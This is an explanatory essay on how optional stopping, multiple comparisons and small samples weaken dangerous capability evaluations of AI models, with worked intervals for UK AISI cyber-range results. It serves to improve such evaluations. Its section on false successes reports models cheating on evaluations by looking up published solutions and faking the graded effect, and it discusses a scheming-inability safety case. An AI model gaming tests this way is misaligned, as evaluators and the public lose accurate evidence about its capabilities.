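# Optional stopping, multiple comparisons and small samples in dangerous capability evaluations

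## What a dangerous capability evaluation can claim

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run these evaluations on their strongest models, mostly late in training or before release, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Government institutes and a few independent organisations run their own. Many evaluations base a conclusion on only a handful of runs, participants or tasks. With so little data, the conclusion can depend on how many attempts the evaluators made, when they stopped, which result they reported and which analyses they had planned.

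### From test to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to complete them. If the model can, the developer takes some action, such as delaying release until it has resolved the risk. If the model cannot, the developer usually infers that it lacks the dangerous ability, often without saying so.

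The cheapest tests compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer already considers safe. They take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large developers. Other tests measure a single skill that experts think would-be attackers lack. The most realistic tests, called uplift studies, are extremely expensive. In these, novices work through a simulated version of the harmful project, some with the model's help and some without.

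Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that all such tests are experiments and that readers should ask what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement supports, as they would with a laboratory paper. Batalis, a biochemist, gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol. This ability is not direct evidence that the model can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The two skills may overlap, but evaluators would need evidence that they do.

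The inference matters because it can affect whether a developer releases a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company substantially rewrote in February 2026, now places capability thresholds among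 its recommendations for the whole industry. California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on such policies in their AI laws.

### Existence, rate and rule-out claims

Suppose evaluators test a hypothetical model on one task, taking over a simulated company network. They give it ten runs, each a complete attempt from a fresh start, and it succeeds once. What can they conclude?

They may make an existence claim: the model can do this at least sometimes. One genuine success settles that.

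Evaluators can say much less about how often the model succeeds. The observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. (The method used to compute this range captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) This result could have come from a model that almost never breaks in or from one that breaks in nearly half the time.

A rule-out claim holds that a model lacks a capability, or succeeds less often than a stated threshold. The single success disproves "the model cannot take over this network" but is consistent with "the model succeeds less than half the time", which the interval supports. How reassuring that second claim is depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry easily and undetected needs only a small success rate per attempt, while one who gets a single chance before the defenders notice needs a high one.

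Now suppose that all ten runs had failed. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1% does so about 90% of the time. At 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only true rates above about 26%. For larger samples, zero successes in *K* runs rule out only rates above about 3/*K* at the same confidence level. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning in language models, applies this approximation to 128 failed runs and gets a ceiling of about 2.3%. That result supports the claim that the model succeeds less than about once in 43 tries, but not the claim that it can never succeed.

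Existence claims also need a threshold. Language models produce their output partly at random, so a correct answer may very rarely turn up by luck. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) therefore counts a question as within a model's reach only if the chance of success on one attempt exceeds a small cutoff, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Luck is a serious concern for short multiple-choice questions, but it is a poor explanation for even one successful network takeover that takes dozens of correct steps in order.

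### Lower bounds without upper bounds

A model's success on a task is stronger evidence about its capability than a failure, regardless of sample size. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to poor elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. Evaluators have no principled method for determining when they have done enough elicitation.

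On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. In Project Naptime, another team then built better software around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. More runs of the original setup would only have narrowed the confidence interval around 5%. That interval covers only random variation under the conditions the evaluators chose, so it would not have accounted for the effect of better software.

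This view is now widely accepted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, describes the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. It also says that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Taken strictly, the argument would forbid every rule-out claim, which seems too strong. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than any attacker could, rather than find its true limit, and they may have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. Evidence could then support or undermine a claim like "no amateur group will get this model to do the task in more than 1% of attempts". Barnett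 and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and they see no equivalent for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out. The claim also weakens over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better prompts and tools often appear soon after a release, so some developers may treat a result as valid for a limited period.

Developers make rule-out claims anyway, because a decision to release requires one. Google DeepMind has publicly argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clarity of that argument. The argument's evidence that the model lacks the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation comes from proxy tasks, so it could be wrong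 if the tests failed to elicit the model's full ability or if the tasks are poor proxies.

### When a success is not a success

The lower bound holds only if the success is real. A grading program may mark a wrong answer as right, the answer may have leaked, or the model may have reached the goal by a route that would not exist outside the test.

Models sometimes cheat on evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own evaluations and found models that had looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles. In another test, models produced the effect that the grading program checked for without using the software flaw the task was about. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model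 evaluations* that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives attempt rates of 7.8% to 14.1%, over 475 runs per model. AISI has people read the transcripts so that successful cheating does not inflate its published results.

Existence claims are especially vulnerable to false successes, since they can rest on a single run. If a test lets through a false success in 1% of runs, a hundred runs will produce at least one about 63% of the time, even from a model with no relevant ability. The remedy is to read the transcript of each success closely, which takes little work when successes are few. In the invented case of one success in ten runs, somebody has to read only one transcript.

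When a model succeeds often, the scoring of doubtful successes can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This rule-out claim is reasonable, but the evidence for it came largely from outside the experiment.

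### False alarms and misses

Evaluators can wrongly conclude that a capability is present (a false alarm) or absent (a miss).

A false alarm first affects the developer, through delay, extra safeguards and lost sales, and it also deprives users of a model that was safe to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it also had a recent security incident to deal with. It paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and accepted monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI could not have recovered the lost time if the evidence about Astra had later proved wrong.

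When an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the harm falls mainly on people other than the developer. They might be the owners of a network that an attacker breaks into or, with a biological weapon, possibly a great many people who have never used the model. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may err on the side of further assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than additional testing. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it is harder to weigh a missed capability against holding back a good model for months.

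For a given amount of data, reducing the chance of missing a dangerous capability raises the chance of a false alarm. Factories face the same tradeoff when they approve a production process from a small sample. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) bases the cutoff on the ratio of the cost of a wrong acceptance to that of a wrong rejection. As the ratio rises, wrong acceptances fall and wrong rejections rise, most sharply for processes near the threshold. For an AI model, if a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act as though the capability is present whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 5%, well short of proof, when a miss is twenty times as bad. The developer usually chooses λ, implicitly, while outsiders bear most of the harm from a miss.

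### Hoping for a negative result

A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may hope for a negative result, which clears the way to release, whereas an academic researcher usually hopes for a positive one, such as evidence that a drug works. But some incentives favor positive results in capability testing too, since an alarming finding can bring an outside evaluator attention and an impressive capability can help sell a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. Outside testers are not fully independent of developers either. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

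This reversal matters because the standard tools of statistics put the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. The best known is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose that an earlier version of the invented model succeeds in 1% of runs. If the new version were no better, it would still succeed at least once in ten runs 9.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.096 and the improvement is not significant. That result would disappoint a company testing a drug, but it would suit a company testing its model for dangerous capabilities, and a smaller study would make it more likely.

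Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Readers can conclude little from a negative result unless they know the study's power. For example, ten runs have a 65% chance of showing at least one success if the true success rate is 10%, but less than a 10% chance if it is 1%.

Choices made during an evaluation can also bias its result. Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. A team can stop after ten failures if it wants to report that a model lacks a capability, or keep testing until an attempt succeeds if it wants a striking result. Making multiple comparisons, by testing many outcomes, groups or models, raises the chance that at least one looks notable by luck. An unplanned analysis is one that researchers choose or change after seeing the data. They may have good reasons,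 but the results can influence their choice.

The usual defence is pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, sample size, stopping rule and analysis before they collect data. Some AI developers sometimes do this. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that pre-registration guards against fishing for results, but warns that it may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators in such a young field often discover a test's flaws only while running it. That description of the work is fair, but the objection is weaker than it looks because a team can depart from a registered plan and say where and why it did so.

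## What the replication crisis showed about flexible research

The case for pre-registration comes mainly from psychology and medicine, where researchers had to explain why so many published findings failed to replicate. In 2011 social psychology's most prestigious journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show that students could sense the future. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) list this among the events that set off psychology's reforms. Bem had followed the field's accepted practices, so anyone who rejected his conclusion had to ask what other false findings those practices could produce.

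### Four ordinary choices

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used real data and a standard statistical test to support a deliberately false conclusion, that listening to a song can make people younger. The paper reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track and then given their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

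The short report left out many details. The researchers had recruited 34 participants, some of whom heard a third song. They had also asked participants ten other questions, including their political orientation and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. They had analysed the results after roughly every ten participants, without planning when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank and the p-value rose to 0.33.

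To measure how much such choices matter, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed. A computer drew random numbers for two groups of 20 from the same bell curve, so any significant difference was a false positive. A researcher who ran one planned test would get a false positive 5% of the time. The team then counted how often, across 15,000 simulated samples, at least one of the analyses available to a more flexible researcher was significant.

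| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes, then test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 participants per group, and add 10 per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Test with or without an adjustment for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
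| All of the above | 60.7% |

Adding the four separate increases would bring the rate to only about 27%. The combined rate is much higher because the options multiply. Three ways to treat the outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four comparisons of conditions make 72 possible analyses. Even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the researcher with all four freedoms still reached significance in 21.5% of the samples.

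Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) rightly objects to reading this result as evidence that most published findings in psychology are false. The 61% is the chance of a false positive for a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist and uses all four freedoms. The share of false findings in a journal also depends on how many of the effects under study are real. *Research Practices that can Prevent an Inflation of False-positive Rates* argues that the inflation shrinks when researchers start from a definite theory and report several replications in one paper. Replications help, but less than they seem to if the researcher keeps the same freedom in each. Two independent studies, each with a 61% false-positive rate, would both produce false positives about 37% of the time.

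### Why another look adds another chance

Optional stopping has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but only because the simulated researcher tested the data just twice. In further simulations by Simmons and colleagues, the researcher started with 10 participants per group and tested again each time one more joined each group, up to 50 per group. The false-positive rate was 22%.

Medical statisticians had worked out the general pattern decades earlier, and Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the first thorough calculations in 1969, in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*. Suppose two cancer treatments are equally good, and doctors compare them after every batch of patients, planning to stop as soon as p < 0.05. The first comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the doctors get one, they stop, and they never see the later patients who would probably have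 pulled the difference back towards zero. Otherwise, they continue. Some of the trials that continue are already close to the threshold, and random variation in the next batch pushes a few of them over it.

The second look therefore raises the total to 8.3%, according to University of Washington (2023) teaching notes on clinical trials. It adds 3.3 points rather than 5 because the second test reuses the first batch of patients, so the two results tend to agree. Each later look adds less, but the total keeps rising. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 14% for five looks, 19% for ten and 32% for fifty. With unlimited looks, the doctors are certain to find a difference eventually.

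These figures are for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, whereas most AI evaluations record each run as a success or a failure. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) reproduces a comparison from the 1969 paper for experiments that test pairs of subjects, one on each treatment, and test for significance after every pair. At ten pairs, the false-positive rate is 19.4% for a continuous outcome but only 5.5% when the researcher records only which treatment won. The second rate is lower because a handful of wins and losses cannot reach significance. Even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625, so the first five tests cannot produce a false positive. The win-or-loss rate rises as more pairs are tested, reaching 22.7% at 100 pairs.

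Few researchers seem to have worried about optional stopping. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop based on interim results. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed the data while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Medicine eventually dealt with the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look. American and European regulators endorsed this solution only in 1998, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

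### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that these problems often apply even to a study with one analysis. A p-value describes what chance alone would produce over many repetitions, so it depends on what the researcher would have done if the data had been different.

Suppose a drug that does nothing is tested on equal numbers of men and women. An honest researcher looks at the averages, notices a larger difference among the women, remembers a theory that would explain it, and runs one test, on the women. If the difference had been larger among the men, the researcher would have tested the men and remembered a different theory. The result is a false positive whenever either group would have reached significance, which happens 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Someone who runs both tests and reports the better one has the same false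 positive rate, so running only one test did not lower it.

Gelman and Loken's best evidence that this happens in practice is a pair of papers published in the same psychology journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, and they compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues reported that ovulation changed women's voting intentions, but they compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy found one effect across all women, while Durante and colleagues found opposite effects in single and married women. Each choice is defensible, and the two teams reached statistical significance with different ones.

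Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but the hypothesis did not specify which days to compare, whether pink counts as red, or which women to exclude. AI evaluators face the same kind of choice when they read the records of failed runs and exclude some because a software tool broke. Those exclusions may be entirely correct, but the evaluators might not have looked for broken tools if the model had done as they expected.

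The weakness of this argument is that critics can raise it against almost any study, since nobody can observe what a team would have done with other data. Pre-registration resolves this by recording the team's choices before it sees the data. Gelman and Loken are nevertheless lukewarm about it for their own research, much of which reanalyses familiar public data, and they say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Where new data are easy to get, they prefer to explore freely and then repeat the study under a fixed plan. Their model is Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment and then repeated the experiment before publishing. The second experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate was right, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

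### What small studies miss and what they exaggerate

*False-Positive Psychology* also led at least one reader to the wrong conclusion. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited them to justify a small sample, arguing that a larger one might have produced a false positive. But a single planned test has a 5% false-positive rate whatever the sample size, and a smaller sample only makes real effects harder to find.

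Small samples also distort the effects that researchers do find. Suppose that 30% of novices can complete a laboratory task unaided and 50% can do so with an AI model's help, a difference that would matter a great deal if the task were a step towards a weapon. An evaluator tests ten novices with the model and ten without. With groups this small, the usual test for comparing two proportions (Fisher's exact test) cannot reach significance unless the groups differ by at least five people, or 50 percentage points. The true difference is 20 points, so the study will miss the effect about 95% of the time, and any significant effect it reports will be at least two and a half times the true size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator would need roughly 93 people in each group.

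*Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) described this problem in neuroscience and explained that low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. If 200 of 1,000 hypotheses are correct, testing the 800 wrong ones at a 5% significance threshold produces about 40 false positives, regardless of power. Studies with 80% power also detect 160 of the correct hypotheses, so about four in five significant results are true. Studies with 20% power detect only 40, so about half are true. *Power failure* estimated the median power of 730 neuroscience studies at 21%.

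Stopping early also exaggerates effects, even when researchers have corrected for repeated looks, because trials are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the estimate. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter on clinical trials, simulates trials with ten planned looks and a threshold at each strict enough to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the estimates averaged 0.53 in trials that reached significance and 0.23 in those that did not.

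### One hundred replications

Many published effects should therefore vanish, and the rest shrink, when researchers repeat the studies with larger samples. The Open Science Collaboration tested this prediction in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) by repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals, with high statistical power and, where available, the original materials. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, only 36% of the replications did, and the replication effects were on average half as large as the original effects.

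These numbers do not show that 64% of the findings were false. Replication Index notes that some researchers blame the difficulty of recreating another team's study, while others suspect that the replications missed real effects. The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. The Open Science Collaboration subjectively judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, but 68% were significant when it pooled the original and new data, on the generous assumption that the originals were unbiased. Still, the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the characteristics of either team did. This would be expected if many of the original results were flukes or exaggerations, and it is harder to explain if the failures were mainly due to clumsy replication.

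### Whether registration changes results

If flexibility produces false positives, removing it should produce fewer positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. The US then opened a public registry where researchers declare that outcome in advance. Of the 25 trials published after that, 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

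A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the cause of the drop. Standard care for heart patients improved over those decades, which left new drugs less room to help, and earlier researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials used different comparison treatments or had different industry backing, and neither explained the change. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but these data cannot show how much.

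*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compares psychology papers from the same period, which avoids the problem of changes over time. Some were registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the 71 registered reports and 96% of the 152 ordinary papers.

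This comparison has a different weakness, which is that researchers choose whether to use registered reports. They may prefer them for ideas they doubt, and 41 of the 71 reports were replications of earlier work, which often set out to check a suspicious finding. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only half found support for their hypothesis. A registered report also guarantees publication whatever the outcome, in addition to fixing the analysis in advance, so the gap between 96% and 44% partly reflects null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. An AI developer that registers its plans privately and chooses which results to publish would get only some of the benefit.

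A deeper objection is that pre-registration doesn't fix weak theory. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that this is psychology's main problem, and that writing down a bad idea first doesn't improve it. Gelman and Loken describe a team that drew conclusions about the political effects of men's upper-body strength after measuring arm circumference, mostly in students. Registering that plan would have made the p-value valid but left the measurement just as poor. Similarly, a registered plan would not make Batalis's error-spotting test measure whether a model can rescue a failed experiment. This is a good reason not to expect too much of pre-registration, but hardly a reason to do without it, since a study can have both weak theory and flexible analysis.

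### What carries over to AI evaluation

The arithmetic applies to AI models unchanged. Three features of the work are different, though, and they do not all make the problem easier.

An automated evaluation is much easier to repeat than a psychology experiment. A team can explore with one batch of runs, settle its scoring rules and prompts, and then collect a fresh batch under a fixed plan, as Nosek, Spies and Motyl did with human participants. For many tasks the second batch would take hours or days, so it is hard to excuse a headline result that comes from the exploratory runs alone. But repeating the same tasks adds no new ones, so a large number of runs can still be a small sample of what the model might be asked to do. Uplift studies are harder to repeat because they need human participants. The ease of repeating automated evaluations also creates a risk, because a team that dislikes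 a result can easily try again.

Models also change much faster than people. The Open Science Collaboration could repeat old experiments because it could still recruit similar participants. An AI developer may release a model's successor within months, and may withdraw the original or change its safeguards before an outside group can replicate the study. In psychology, later studies could correct earlier ones, though slowly and painfully, but a decision to release a model usually has to rest on the first study. Any protection against flexible analysis must therefore be in place before the results come in.

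The bias may also run the other way, because a developer may hope for a null result and the same freedoms can produce one. Suppose that a model does help novices, and that each of four independent analyses has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At least one of them will come out null 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), close to the 61% false-positive rate in *False-Positive Psychology*. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a developer who can choose among them will still miss the effect more often than the nominal 20% of the time. Stopping early also makes a null result more likely. A team that quits after ten failures runs a 35% risk of missing a 10% success rate, whereas a plan for 30 runs would have cut that risk to 4%.

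Some of psychology's safeguards therefore need to be changed to protect against missed effects rather than false alarms. A strict correction for testing many outcomes reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, as OpenAI's 2024 biological threat study illustrates. The minimum of 20 participants per group that Simmons and colleagues proposed would give little protection against a convenient null, given that the invented laboratory study needed about 93. A registered plan for a rule-out claim should state the smallest effect that would matter and show that the study has a good chance of detecting it. If developers have been steering towards nulls, such plans should increase the share of evaluations that find a dangerous capability, which is the opposite of the effect that Kaplan and Irvin saw in heart trials.

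## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model must attack without human help. They test whether the model can chain many steps together and recover when one fails. They are among the most influential automated evaluations, but they use only ten or twelve runs per model, even though a team can repeat an automated evaluation as often as its time and budget allow.

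AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that runs from exploring a network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones to score partial progress. The network is an easy target because it is small and weakly defended, nobody responds to the intrusion, and there is no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, adds industrial control systems.

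### Results from April to December 2026

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

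AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed between reports. gentic.news, summarising AISI's first results, gave 2 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the difference. Since the total stayed at ten, AISI may have rescored a failure, replaced a run it judged faulty, or started again with ten new runs. If it did ten new runs, the combined result would be 5 successes in 20, but rerunning only the failures would bias the success rate upwards, because it could add successes but not remove any. The extra success also moved GPT-5.5 from just behind the first Mythos checkpoint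 to level with it.

Zero Energy, the hardest range, took AISI five months to build. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in this one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve against 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time of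 GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of its median.

### The exact interval

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with very different true success rates. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives the range. It assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same probability *p* of success, and that the evaluators did not let the results determine the number of runs. (AISI has built a separate tool for deciding when to stop.)

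Under these assumptions, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. The upper limit of the interval is the rate at which a result as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 3 of 10, this means adding the probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸ + 120*p*³(1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.025

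The solution is about 65%. The lower limit, about 7%, is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Each limit has a 2.5% risk of error, so the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The calculation is simpler when every run succeeds. A model with success rate *p* succeeds twelve times in a row with probability *p*¹². Setting this to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. The upper limit is 100%.

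| Range | Model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
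| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Each success supports the claim that a model can do the task at all, but most of the estimated success rates are imprecise. An attacker would need about 15 attempts on average to take over a network like The Last Ones at a 7% success rate, but fewer than two at 65%. The Zero Energy results are much more informative, even though they come from only one or two more runs, because a perfect score rules out all low and moderate success rates.

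### Why standard error bars fail

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the observed rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and ten results are too few to rely on that approximation. For 1 success in 10 runs, the formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%, although a success rate can't be negative. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives 100% ± 0%, although twelve runs can't establish that the true rate is exactly 100%.

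Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how many of the 80,000 intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data, also fell short.

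The shortfall is larger for the low success rates that matter in many dangerous capability evaluations. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 10% gets ten runs. It has a 35% chance of failing all ten, in which case the standard formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%. Across all possible results, the standard 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time, while the exact interval contains it about 99% of the time.

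That 99% is itself a flaw, because a 95% interval that is right 99% of the time is wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, a different approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely rates. The Wilson interval for 3 of 10 runs from 11% to 60%, compared with 7% to 65% for the exact one, and its lower limit for 12 of 12 is 76% rather than 74%. Either the Wilson or the exact interval would be fine for AISI's results. The exact interval guarantees its stated confidence, which seems worth a few percentage points of extra width when a release decision may depend on the limit.

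These intervals apply only to The Last Ones, because every run repeats the same task. Pooling repeated runs across tasks causes a similar problem. AISI also has a suite of 95 hacking puzzles, according to gentic.news. Five runs at each would produce 475 results, but a model that solves a puzzle once will probably solve it again, so treating the results as independent would make the interval far too narrow. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the groups contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size.

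### Three successes against six

The later Mythos checkpoint succeeded in six of 10 runs on The Last Ones, and the first succeeded in three of 10. Fisher's exact test assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good, so the nine successes are equally likely to fall on any of the 20 runs. Of the 167,960 ways to place them, 62,120 give a split at least as uneven as six to three, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.37, so chance could easily explain the difference.

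The test had too little power for this result to show that the checkpoints were equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten runs would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. To raise that to 80%, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious in small samples and recommend a Bayesian comparison. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the data give a probability of about 90% that the later checkpoint has the higher rate. This is more useful than a p-value to someone deciding whether to prepare for a more capable model, because a p-value doesn't measure how likely the later checkpoint is to be better.

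The Cooling Tower results also favor the later checkpoint, which completed the range three times, while the first never did. If the first also had ten runs there, the combined score across both ranges was 3 of 20 against 9 of 20. Randomly shuffling the results between the checkpoints within each range gives a gap that large about 7% of the time. Further training also usually makes a model more capable. The later checkpoint was very probably better, but the data are not enough to tell whether its success rate rose slightly, doubled or tripled.

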